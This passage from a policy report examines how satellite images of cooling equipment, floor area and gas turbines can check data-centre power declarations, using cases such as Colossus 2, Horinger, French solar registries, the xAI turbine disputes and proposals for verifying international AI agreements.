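No meter reading or detailed permit is available to check any of these estimates. Horinger shows that the method can produce a plausible estimate in a country with few public documents, but not how accurate that estimate is. Even here, the analysts needed some local information. They worked out Building 2's expected opening date from a government notice about its completion and an assumed three months for installing servers.

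### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary of their argument, the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to extract from an image. FAS accepts that satellites cannot detect chips or other indoor hardware, but replies that images can still independently verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

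The estimate for Horinger shows how much the objection matters for computing power. Cottier and Bye combined the power estimate with sales figures and an assumed four-month delay between sale and installation. From these they estimated that the operating buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They converted the total into the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, a nearly fourfold range.

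They also checked the result against Huawei's chip sales. By August 2026 the site would have used about 11 per cent of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March. This check rules out estimates that would need more chips than Huawei had sold, but an estimate twice as high would also have passed.

Horinger has 18 per cent of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 do more computing per watt. Even with a perfect power estimate, an analyst who assumed that the two sites had equally efficient chips would have overestimated Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

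Heim and Pilz's objection is therefore right about chips, which analysts have to infer from other sources. It is also persuasive about power consumption, but less so about power capacity. An estimate based on counting cooling units at Colossus 2 came within about 16 per cent of the later figure and showed that a claim of 1 GW was premature, which makes the method useful for checking a declaration of megawatts rather than chips.

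### Capacity and actual consumption

Cooling units, generators and substations indicate how much power a site could use, which can be far more than it draws. Moving fans show that a cooling system is on, but not how much heat it is removing. As FAS points out, an analyst can count cooling towers but cannot determine the speed of their fans. An operator with a half-empty hall may still have every fan turning, because running more fans at a lower speed saves electricity. A fan's electricity use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so 14 fans at half speed move about as much air as seven at full speed but use a quarter of the electricity.

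Vapour is equally hard to interpret. A plume is easiest to see in cold or humid weather, and a cooling tower under full load may produce no visible vapour on a warm, dry day. An image also records only one moment, so it can't show an operator's energy use over a whole year.

Thermal images are stronger evidence of power use than a row of fans, because they record heat leaving the site. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image, at 3.5 m resolution, that shows where heat was escaping from a working bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The article also gives a figure of 700 MW, but this is the reported consumption of the town's best-known mine, not a measurement from the image, and SatVu did not say which facility it had photographed. To estimate power from such images, researchers would need to compare them with meter readings from the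 same hour, at several sites and in different weather.

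## Deciding whether a declaration is wrong

The operator of the example building declares 100 MW of IT power, but the 40 chillers outside would support only an estimated 60 MW. The estimate could be wrong, so the analyst has to know how often a gap this large would appear if the declaration were honest. Under the assumptions set out below, it would appear about 2.6 per cent of the time, which is rare enough to justify questioning the operator but not accusing it.

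A careful analyst would work through six steps:

1. Make sure that the declaration and the image refer to the same date and the same quantity.
2. Estimate the quantity, with an error range.
3. Compare the estimate with the declaration, using a threshold chosen beforehand.
4. Look for a second source whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.
5. Ask the operator to explain any remaining gap.
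6. Inspect the building, or pass the case to an authority that can.

### Matching dates and definitions

A data centre's power capacity can change greatly within a few weeks. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus had 35 MW of IT power on 11 August 2024 and 139 MW on 2 September. If an analyst compared an honest declaration for the first date with an image from the second, the site would appear to have about four times its declared power. Dates in such timelines are also approximate because new images and filings arrive irregularly. Epoch AI therefore gives the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached each milestone.

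Differences in definition can create gaps nearly as large. The half-empty building in the first section has 10 MW of servers and cooling for 24 MW, so it would appear to have 2.4 times its truthfully declared power.

Surplus cooling is weak evidence that an operator has understated its power. A shortage of cooling is much stronger evidence that the operator has overstated it, because servers cannot run for long without cooling. The analyst must still be sure that no cooling equipment is hidden indoors.

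### The smallest detectable misstatement

The calculation assumes that the ratio of estimated power to true power is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. It also assumes that the estimates are unbiased, with half too high and half too low. An estimate is then as likely to be double the true figure as half of it.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its cooling-based estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. On a bell curve, 80 per cent of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, and 99 per cent lie below a point 2.33 standard deviations above it. This gives:

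standard deviation = ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28 = 0.263

99 per cent threshold = e^(2.33 × 0.263) = about 1.8

An analyst who flags a declaration as too low only when the estimate is more than 1.8 times the declared figure will wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest declarations. Flagging a declaration as too high only when it is more than 1.8 times the estimate will wrongly flag another 1 per cent, so an analyst who uses both tests will wrongly flag 2 per cent.

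For estimates based on floor area, the middle half of the power densities that Guidi and colleagues found gives a standard deviation of 0.487 and a threshold factor of 3.1. The median density implies about 32 MW of facility power for the example building, so the analyst could flag only a declaration below about 10 MW or above about 99 MW.

The analyst has only a 50% chance of detecting a misstatement exactly as large as the threshold, because half the estimates of its size will fall below the threshold. The last column shows how large a misstatement must be for the analyst to detect it nine times out of ten.

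| Evidence | Threshold for a flag | Misstatement caught 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Floor area | 3.1 times | 5.8 times |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |

An operator with 100 MW could thus declare 60 MW and would usually escape a flag. Declaring 35 MW would usually produce one.

Satellite images can reveal much smaller misstatements of building area. Tracing errors are small in a 50 cm image, but upstairs offices and a rooftop plant room could together add about 16 per cent to the example building's real floor area without changing its outline. If the declared area of a supposedly single-storey building exceeded the traced area by more than that, the difference would need an explanation, such as a basement. These figures come from examples because nobody has published the error distribution for hand-traced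 data centres.

### Weaknesses in the assumptions

The 80 per cent figure describes ordinary errors and gives little information about the rare, large ones that matter for a 99 per cent threshold. Mistaking one type of cooling for another, as Epoch's analysts did at Microsoft's Fairwater site, can produce an estimate several times too high. If such mistakes tripled 3 per cent of estimates, the share of honest declarations wrongly flagged as too low would rise from 1 per cent to almost 4 per cent.

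The estimates may also be biased for some buildings. At Google's Omaha site, the estimate from the cooling towers would be at least 175 MW of IT power per building, but Epoch AI lists 79 MW. If Google declared 79 MW, the 1.8 threshold would flag it. That threshold is therefore probably too low for a serious accusation, at least until researchers have tested the cooling model on more sites with known capacity.

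### Testing the claim about Colossus 2

The 1.8 threshold can be applied to a real case, Elon Musk's claim of 1 GW for Colossus 2 in January 2026. His claim can be compared with Epoch AI's cooling estimate of 350 MW, which 3DTested reported.

If Musk meant IT power, the claim was 2.9 times the estimate. If he meant facility power, dividing the claim by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 714 MW of IT power, which is twice what the cooling could support. Both ratios exceed 1.8, so the claim fails under either definition.

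Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. By its later estimates, with a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, facility power passed 1 GW between 6 April and 15 June, as forecast. Musk had also promised an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April, which Epoch AI now projects for February 2027. His promise was a forecast rather than a declaration, as was Khazna's opening date for Ajman.

### False accusations and missed violations

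A false accusation means flagging an honest declaration, and a missed violation means not flagging a false one. With the same evidence, raising the threshold for flagging reduces false accusations but increases missed violations. The table shows this trade-off for cooling-based estimates when an operator has understated its power capacity.

| Threshold | Honest declarations flagged | Caught if true power is 1.5 times the declared figure | Caught if it is 2 times | Caught if it is 3 times |
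|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10% | 60% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 46% | 84% | 99% |
| 1.8 | 1% | 22% | 62% | 97% |
| 2.3 | 0.1% | 6% | 33% | 86% |

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 declarations, of which 20 state only half the true power capacity. At a threshold of 1.8, the analyst catches about 12 of the 20 but also flags about 10 honest operators. Nearly half the flags are wrong, even though only 1 per cent of honest operators receive one. At 1.4, the analyst catches 18 false declarations but flags 98 honest operators.

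The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If the regulator only writes to ask which buildings the figure covers, a threshold of 1.4 may be reasonable. A public accusation or a fine would need a much higher threshold, and preferably evidence from inside the building. The analyst should choose the threshold before seeing the estimate, since reasons for a lower one are easy to find when the operator already looks suspicious.

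### Adding a second source

The analyst combines two independent estimates by averaging their logarithms, weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard deviation. The cooling estimate gets 77 per cent of the weight and the floor-area estimate 23 per cent. The combined standard deviation is 0.231, which gives the threshold of 1.7.

Floor area therefore helps only a little, and less if its errors are correlated with those of the cooling estimate. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined threshold would return to 1.8 and floor area would add almost nothing. Analysts can create such a correlation themselves if they keep rechecking a cooling estimate until it looks plausible for a building of that size, because the estimate then depends partly on floor area.

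In the example building, the declared 100 MW of IT power corresponds to 140 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The estimates of facility power are 84 MW from cooling and 32 MW from floor area, with a weighted average of about 68 MW. The declared equivalent of 140 MW is 2.1 times this average, so the combined test flags the declaration, although the test based on cooling alone did not.

But the floor-area figure is based on the power density of mostly cloud data centres. At the density planned for the Stargate campus in Saline Township, the same floor area would support 184 MW, and the declaration would be only 1.4 times the combined estimate. The analyst should find out what kind of data centre this is before relying on the flag.

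Two power estimates are not independent if both rely on counts of the same equipment. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI's chiller counts at Colossus 2 agree closely, so a counting mistake is unlikely. But if both overestimated the capacity of each chiller, both totals would be too high.

A permit or a utility's record of the grid connection is more useful because it does not depend on the image. If such a record were within a factor of 1.2 of the true power 80 per cent of the time, combining it with the cooling estimate would lower the threshold to about 1.3. FAS treats satellite images as one of several tools for verifying AI agreements.

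### Asking the operator and inspecting

The operator can quickly explain many gaps between the declared figure and the estimate from images. The analyst can ask which buildings the declaration covers, whether it describes installed servers or the building's capacity, and how many cooling units are spares. The analyst should also ask for documents that can confirm the answers, such as as-built drawings, electrical diagrams and dated meter readings. A vague reply is a reason to investigate further but does not prove that the figure is false.

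An inspector can measure rooms, read the ratings on electrical equipment and check the meters. One visit can settle a disputed floor area, but perhaps not annual energy use, which requires records for the whole year, or installed power on an earlier date if the operator has since moved servers. An outside analyst normally has no right to enter, so a check may have to end without explaining the difference between the declared figure and the estimate from satellite images.

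### Averaging over many sites

An analyst can detect smaller misstatements by checking many declarations together, for example all those from one company. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error falls with the square root of the number of sites. With 100 sites, an average understatement of 6 per cent would reach the 99 per cent threshold.

Averaging does not remove an error that every estimate shares. For example, if the analyst assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 when the true value is 1.2, every estimate of facility power is 17 per cent too high. The table shows the results of applying the 99 per cent test to the average ratio of estimate to declaration when every declaration is honest but every estimate has this excess as well as its random error. The average is geometric, so an estimate of double the true value cancels an estimate of half the true value.

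| Number of sites | Threshold for the average | Chance of wrongly flagging an honest company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 4% |
| 4 | 1.36 | 12% |
| 25 | 1.13 | 73% |
| 100 | 1.06 | More than 99.9% |

Adding more sites makes the random error smaller and the threshold stricter, until the shared error alone is enough to cause a flag. To avoid this, the analyst has to measure the shared error on sites whose true power is known, or at least repeat the test with every plausible value of the shared assumption.

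### The audit of French solar registries

The closest full-scale example of checking declarations from above is an audit of France's records of rooftop solar panels. In *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2026) used aerial photographs with 20 cm pixels to check the records of small installations, those with a peak output of up to 36 kW. Their main comparison was with the connection records of RTE, the national grid operator. Two of the four researchers are or were affiliated with RTE.

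Their software found 589,623 installations with a combined capacity of 2.90 GW. They then corrected this figure for false detections and missed panels:

corrected capacity = detected capacity × precision ÷ recall

They did this separately for 93 areas, most of them single French departments, because the software performed better in some places than in others. To measure precision, they checked 18,023 detections by eye. To measure recall, they collected 13,847 real installations from OpenStreetMap and their own search of the photographs, then counted how many the software had found. The corrected total was 4.03 GW, with a 99 per cent credible interval of 3.96 to 4.11 GW.

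Recall was 0.84 for the model itself but only 0.61 after the full processing chain, which includes steps such as discarding panels that do not match a mapped building. If Kasmi and colleagues had used 0.84, their corrected total would have been only about 2.9 GW, and the registry would have looked about a third too high. (They give a benchmark recall of 0.96 elsewhere, which would have made the mistake even larger.)

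They also counted only the installations connected by the day each municipality was photographed, which reduced the registry's total from 4.89 to 3.90 GW. Without this step, an up-to-date registry would have appeared to overstate capacity by 21 per cent.

They flagged an area only if its registered capacity fell outside the 99 per cent interval for that area. With 93 areas, chance alone should produce about one false flag. They flagged 33, of which 25 had too little registered capacity and eight had too much. In the worst case, Corse-du-Sud in Corsica, 61 per cent of the estimated capacity was missing from the registry. Nationally, the registered and estimated totals differed by only 3.3 per cent, partly because local errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

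Even so, the national registry figure of 3.90 GW falls just outside the national interval, so the same rule would flag the whole country. Kasmi and colleagues do not claim a national shortfall, because the result depends on how they converted panel area into power. They assumed 5.5 m² per kilowatt and considered 5.0 to 6.0 plausible. Across that range, the corrected total would fall from about 4.4 to 3.7 GW, so the registry could be too low or too high. The published interval is much narrower because it covers only the uncertainty in precision and recall, and averaging over 800,000 installations does not reduce an error in the conversion.

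The local results were more robust. Of the 25 areas flagged for missing capacity, 15 remained flagged across the whole range of conversions. In a separate test that allowed for errors varying with installation size, 18 remained flagged, with a combined 172 MW missing.

Much of this shortfall seems to come from how records reach RTE. Relative to what the software detected, municipalities served by small local grid companies had 42 per cent less registered capacity than others in the same department. Kasmi and colleagues attribute 77 of the 172 MW to this problem and could not explain the other 95 MW. They warn that some detected panels may be disconnected or exempt from registration, so a gap does not prove that anyone failed to report.

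A registry's definitions can cause false accusations. France's public registry, for example, leaves out figures for municipalities with fewer than ten installations, to protect privacy. Kasmi and colleagues found that 32 areas appeared to be missing capacity when they added up the published municipal figures, but only eight did when they used departmental totals, which include the hidden installations.

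### Applying the French method to data centres

The correction for precision and recall could help a regulator estimate a region's total data-centre capacity, including undeclared sites. It would not show whether one operator's declaration is true, because it adjusts the regional total rather than the figure for a single site. The regulator would have to measure recall at the end of the search, after analysts had followed the leads, bought the images and rejected doubtful buildings.

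Dates also need to be matched for data centres, and more strictly. French rooftop capacity was growing by about 25 per cent a year, so each month of uncertainty in the dates added only about 2 per cent to the error. A single data centre can grow by far more than 2 per cent in a month, as Colossus did.

The biggest obstacle is the small number of sites. Kasmi and colleagues used at least 80 known installations to measure recall in each area, while Epoch AI's database contains only 99 sites worldwide. If true recall were 0.61, a sample of 80 would measure it to within about 11 percentage points, and a sample of ten only to within about 30.

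Data centres also vary much more in size. The French correction works best if the software finds large and small installations equally well, as it roughly did below 36 kW. Missing one data centre the size of Colossus 2 would leave out as much power as missing 19 data centres of 50 MW.

The other major obstacle is the lack of metered values to check estimates against. Kasmi and colleagues could check their conversion from area to power against the registered sizes of hundreds of thousands of installations, in areas where the registry and the images already agreed. For data centres, Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases. If individual estimates vary as much as assumed above, two sites could establish the average bias only to within a factor of about 1.4, even if both estimates matched the true capacity exactly. Ten sites would reduce this uncertainty to about 18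 per cent, 30 sites to about 10 per cent, and 100 sites to about 5 per cent.

The reference sites would need documented capacities and meter readings taken at full load, since a half-empty hall would make a correct estimate look too high. They would also need to include each common type of cooling, because a correction measured on air-cooled chillers might be wrong for cooling towers.

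## Imagery in permit enforcement, taxation and AI agreements

In permit enforcement and taxation, an overhead image can lead to a lawsuit, a fine or a tax bill, so the analyst has to check what the law requires before comparing it with the image. Counting the gas turbines at xAI's data centres in and around Memphis was easy, but it did not settle whether they were legal.

### The Memphis turbines

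xAI started building Colossus in South Memphis in the spring of 2024 and ran it partly on temporary gas turbines. These emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and large ones normally need an air permit. According to *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), a complaint to the Shelby County Health Department, a county attorney said on 1 August 2024 that there were no construction or operating applications for the site's address. The letter's emission estimates cover 14 smaller turbines and at least one larger model.

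Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal non-profit, on 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines at the site. SELC also released thermal images in April, which revealed that xAI had been operating more than 30 turbines, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. An ordinary photograph can show that a turbine is on the site, but heat is better evidence that it is running.

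On 2 July 2025 the health department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported that they would have selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) objected that the decision ignored hundreds of residents who had spoken out against the request. FAS counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from 19 October and concluded that xAI was within the permitted number.

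FAS also describes the 35 turbines as a clear violation of a 2024 offer to permit 15 temporary ones, but the other records suggest a different sequence. The county had no application on file in August 2024, and the permit for 15 turbines came after the flight and covered permanent machines. On the day of the flight, xAI was apparently relying on an exemption for temporary turbines rather than a permit for 15.

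The legal dispute was about that exemption, which the county applied to turbines on site for up to 364 days. If the county was right, the temporary turbines needed no permit, whether there were 15 or 35. Otherwise, removing 20 of them would probably not have made the rest legal.

A series of dated images could test the 364-day limit. If the same turbine appeared in the same place for 13 months, it would have exceeded the limit for the exemption. But if the company had swapped it for an identical model halfway through, the images might look the same, and an inspector would need the serial numbers to tell the two apart.

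The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the group Young, Gifted & Green appealed against the July permit. On 15 December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one. According to Tri-State Defender, xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", and the health department's lawyer said the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the department the turbines needed no permit. Floodlight reports that EPA policy had long required one. SELC complained that the board had dismissed the case without considering its legal merits. xAI had removed the temporary turbines by then, and their removal counted in its favour.

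The October image supports only part of FAS's conclusion. Twelve turbines are within a limit of 15, but the image cannot show whether the catalysts were working or how much pollution the turbines emitted. Checking those conditions requires measurements at the exhaust stacks.

### The Southaven lawsuit

The dispute then moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI's gas plant supplies Colossus 2. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court on 14 April, the NAACP alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit, and that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

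The legal conclusion does not depend on an exact count. A new plant of this kind needs a federal permit if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The NAACP's total works out at about 63 tons per turbine, so four average turbines would reach the threshold. If an analyst counted 20 turbines instead of 27, the estimated emissions would still be far above it, provided the per-turbine figure was roughly right.

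As in Memphis, the argument was about an exemption. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the state regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. Under the federal rule that the NAACP cites, a turbine mounted on a vehicle is still stationary if it is not meant to move while it is working. A sharp image might show the trailers and seem to support the company, even though trailers alone do not make the turbines mobile under that rule.

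On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra M. Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but found the court was not bound by that view. She also rejected the argument that citizen groups' lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. On 19 October the same court had refused a Justice Department bid to end the case. The October rulings allow the case to continue but impose no penalty. The NAACP is seeking pollution controls and up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

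xAI had a chance to respond before the case reached court, because the NAACP sent it formal notice on 13 February, 60 days before suing.

Gizmodo's *xAI got sued over its gas turbines so it naturally added more* cites a state regulator's figure of 46 turbines, including 19 that xAI reportedly installed between late March and early May. An image taken when the NAACP filed its complaint could therefore have shown any number from 27 to 46. Gizmodo could not verify the figure independently, but a dated satellite image might have made that possible.

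| Date | Site | Turbines | Permit position |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | At least 15 | No application on file on 1 August |
| 31 March 2025 | Memphis | 35 | County treats temporary turbines as exempt |
| 19 October 2025 | Memphis | 12 | Permit for 15 permanent turbines |
| December 2025 | Southaven | 27 | No air permit, according to the NAACP; state regulator considers them exempt |
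| May 2026 | Southaven | 46 | Lawsuit pending over the first 27 |

### Swimming pools, fields and livestock farms

Governments also use overhead images to check thousands of small declarations at once. In October 2021 the French tax authority began using software from Google and Capgemini to find undeclared swimming pools, which increase property tax. By August 2022 the authority had found 20,356 such pools in nine departments, worth about €10 million in tax.

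The French press reported an early error rate of about 30 per cent. The software mistook some solar panels for pools and missed some house extensions under trees. If three in ten detections were wrong, finding 20,356 real pools would also have produced about 8,700 false alarms. Tax officials therefore check the detections before billing anyone, and owners can explain why they owe nothing. For example, a pool that can be moved without demolishing it is generally not taxable, and an aerial photograph may not show whether a pool can be moved.

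Since 2023, EU countries have also had to monitor subsidised farmland, mainly with free Sentinel images. Software compares a field's appearance over the season with what the farmer claimed to be growing or doing there. If the result is unclear, officials can ask for a photograph tagged with its location, or visit the field. Farmers can correct their claim after a warning, so a false alarm does them less harm.

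Each country has to assess the quality of its monitoring every year. Accuracy depends partly on the shape of the field. A field 100 m square that lines up with the pixel grid covers 100 Sentinel-2 pixels, 64 of which do not touch its edge. A strip of the same area, 20 m wide and 500 m long, has no pixels clear of its edge, so neighbouring land can easily affect the result.

Large American livestock farms are a closer parallel to data centres, because they have long roofs and there is no complete public list of them. In *Deep Learning to Map Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations* (2019), Handan-Nader and Ho trained a model to find poultry farms in aerial photographs of North Carolina. The model found 15 per cent more farms than environmental groups had found by hand. Handan-Nader and Ho estimated that, with the model's help, people could find 95 per cent of the large farms by checking fewer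 than 10 per cent of the images.

Chugg and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Environmental Enforcement with Near Real-Time Monitoring*, looked for unpermitted extensions to farms in satellite images with 3 m resolution. Given one farm that had expanded and one that had not, their method would rank the expanded farm as more suspicious 86 per cent of the time. This accuracy is useful for deciding which farms to inspect first but far too low for issuing fines automatically.

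Even a correct detection may not show a violation. A livestock farm generally needs a federal water permit only if it discharges pollution into protected waters, and a picture of its roof cannot show whether it does. Officials have to gather further evidence, which the owner can challenge in court.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known international body that checks declarations with satellite images. States declare their nuclear material and facilities to the agency, and its inspectors verify that none of the material has gone missing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states have told it and to plan inspections.

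Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. These states provide a map of each nuclear site and describe the use of every building on it. An analyst can compare the map with a recent image and look for buildings that the state left out. The agency can then ask for an explanation or send inspectors, usually with 24 hours' notice. The image does not have to show what a building is for, because the inspectors can find out.

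A state can refuse an inspection even when satellite images support the case for it, as North Korea did over its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. In 1992 the agency's laboratory measurements contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. In February 1993 the agency's governing board saw American satellite images of two suspected waste sites that North Korea had not declared, which strengthened the suspicions raised by the measurements. The agency demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the agency referred the case to the United Nations Security Council.

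An AI agency could copy most of this procedure, starting with a map and a description of each building. It would have more trouble detecting past activity. Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which can remain for years. AI chips removed before an inspection leave no comparable trace.

### Treaties that protect satellites

Arms-control treaties call a country's own satellites and other remote sensors its "national technical means" of verification. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's national technical means or to obstruct them through deliberate concealment. Later treaties, including New START, which expired in February 2026, repeated these commitments.

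The 1972 treaty did not require either country to change its existing construction practices. A similar rule for AI would prohibit a government from building a false roof to hide its cooling units. It might not prohibit a design that already kept the cooling out of sight, such as that of Amazon's standard data centres. Negotiators would therefore need to agree which equipment must stay visible.

A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further by letting the United States ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of launcher shelters at certain missile bases so that satellites could see inside. The Soviet Union had six hours to comply. Opening the roof of a data hall would be impractical and would reveal little about the chips, but governments could agree to uncover outdoor equipment on request.

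These commitments protect a government's satellites but do not oblige commercial companies to sell images, so an AI agency that relied on the market might be unable to buy images of a region during a war. The agency's founding agreement could require members to supply images or pay for guaranteed access.

### Imagery in proposals for AI agreements

Wasil and colleagues give imagery a larger role than most other proposals do. They describe ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training of AI models. Remote sensing is one of the five that a government can use without the suspected country's permission, along with whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

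Some researchers suggest that commercial satellites could identify specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. Identifying cooling units is realistic for large sites, but spotting equipment movements is doubtful because a lorry delivering servers looks like any other lorry. They also call infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, though nobody has yet published a test of whether these images can distinguish data centres from other warm buildings.

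The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, relies more on controlling chips, a position its researchers Scher and Thiergart took in the survey discussed earlier. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would restrict groups of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, and ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

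Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers that draw about 20 kW in total, one twenty-fifth of the EU's reporting threshold. No satellite could detect such a small load inside an ordinary building. The limit is low because even a small group of chips can do a lot of computing over time. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, and 160 would take six months. Images could help find a large undeclared data centre, but enforcing the limit would depend on chip records and monitoring.

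*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, none of which is devoted to imagery. One layer is security features built into the chips, and two use monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

The proposals differ partly because they are meant to check different rules. If an agreement limits how many large data centres a country may build, images can reveal a violation while the site is still under construction. But a data centre could start breaking a limit on what its computers may do without any visible change to the building.

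### Small, dispersed, converted and underground sites

Like Scher and Thiergart, Wasil and colleagues note that a country could divide its computing among smaller sites. They add that it could disguise a data centre as another facility that uses a lot of energy. But dividing a project means more sites, more network connections and more people who know about it, so whistleblowers or customs records might reveal what satellites missed.

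A converted factory already has a roof, a road and often a large grid connection, so a search for new buildings would miss it. Comparing newer images with older ones could reveal the conversion, as at Colossus, but only if the operator puts the new equipment outdoors.

Satellite images can't show the building of an underground data centre, but the site still has to get rid of its heat. Wasil and colleagues mention that water could carry the heat away, which would leave no chillers to count. Excavation is harder to hide, so archive images from the construction period might be more useful than new ones, although they would show only that someone had dug a large space, not why.

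### From power to computing

Even a perfect measurement of a site's power would not show whether it had broken a limit on computing. The amount of computing depends on how efficient the chips are and how long they run:

operations = IT power × running time × operations per joule

A data centre that uses 100 MW of IT power for 30 days would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations if each H100 accounts for 1.4 kW and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Chips that do 2.5 times as much computing per watt, which is the difference between Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site, would raise the total to 1.9 × 10^26. Running those chips for 90 days would raise it to 5.6 × 10^26, which is 7.5 times the original total with the same buildings and power.

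A large total also does not prove that anyone trained a large model, because the operator might have used the time to answer users' questions or train many small models. Wasil and colleagues expect that energy data could give a reasonable estimate of a site's computing, but they warn that coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

### Legal and security objections

American law gives industrial sites limited protection from aerial photography. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the EPA did not need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft. But it suggested that a warrant might be necessary for highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology. Anyone can now buy satellite images at 30 cm resolution, so this reservation should matter less for commercial images than for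 those from spy satellites.

Thermal images may be more contentious. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to scan a home with a thermal imager. The decision relied heavily on the privacy of the home, so a data-centre operator would have a weaker case against thermal imaging.

A court may still accept evidence from an unlawful flight in a civil case. In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon* (2024), Michigan's Supreme Court allowed a township to use drone photographs in a zoning dispute without deciding whether the flight was an unlawful search. Other countries have their own rules, so an international agency would need permission in its founding agreement to collect and use images.

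Publishing a labelled satellite image of a data centre's substations and cooling could help someone plan an attack. The added risk is probably small for many American sites, because free map services already show similar images and the Memphis utility published its own map of the Colossus substations. The risk is greater for sites in war zones or at secret locations.

Governments may also be reluctant to publish images from their own satellites, because the detail reveals how good the satellites are. But if only the accusing government can see the image, other countries have to take its word. A commercial image is therefore often better public evidence, even if it is less sharp. An agency could publish the image's date, supplier and catalogue number without the labels, and other governments could then buy the same image and check it.

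Some operators will object that even a power estimate reveals trade secrets. An agency could keep individual estimates confidential, as the EU does with its reports, and publish only whether each site passed. The public would then have to trust the agency's analysts, so outside experts would need some way to review their work.

### Meters, chip records and inspections

The table compares some of the other methods that Wasil and colleagues describe. Most of the weaknesses come from their own assessment.

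| Method | What it adds to an image | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Energy monitoring | Electricity the site actually uses | A data centre inside a power plant could be hard to distinguish |
| Customs data | Movement of chips across borders | Misses locally made chips and older stock |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of chips | Shell companies can hide the buyer |
| Whistleblowers | What people are doing inside | Secrecy, or a very small staff |
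| Data-centre inspections | The size of the data centre and the hardware in it | The country has to grant access |
| Chip location tracking | Where the chips are | Needs rules for chip makers and more development |
| Chip-based reporting | Unauthorised use of the chips | Needs rules for chip makers and more development |

Suppose a country declares a site with 20 MW of IT power, and new images show enough cooling for about 60 MW. That exceeds the thresholds worked out earlier for flagging a site, but the operator might have installed the cooling before the servers. The agency could first ask for dated meter readings. If the site had never drawn more than 25 MW, including cooling, the declaration would look plausible.

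If the readings had instead risen to 70 MW, the agency could check whether the country had reported enough chips to use that much power. Inspectors could then count the racks and compare the chips' serial numbers with the records. They would also need to check the meter, since an operator could route some of the electricity around it.
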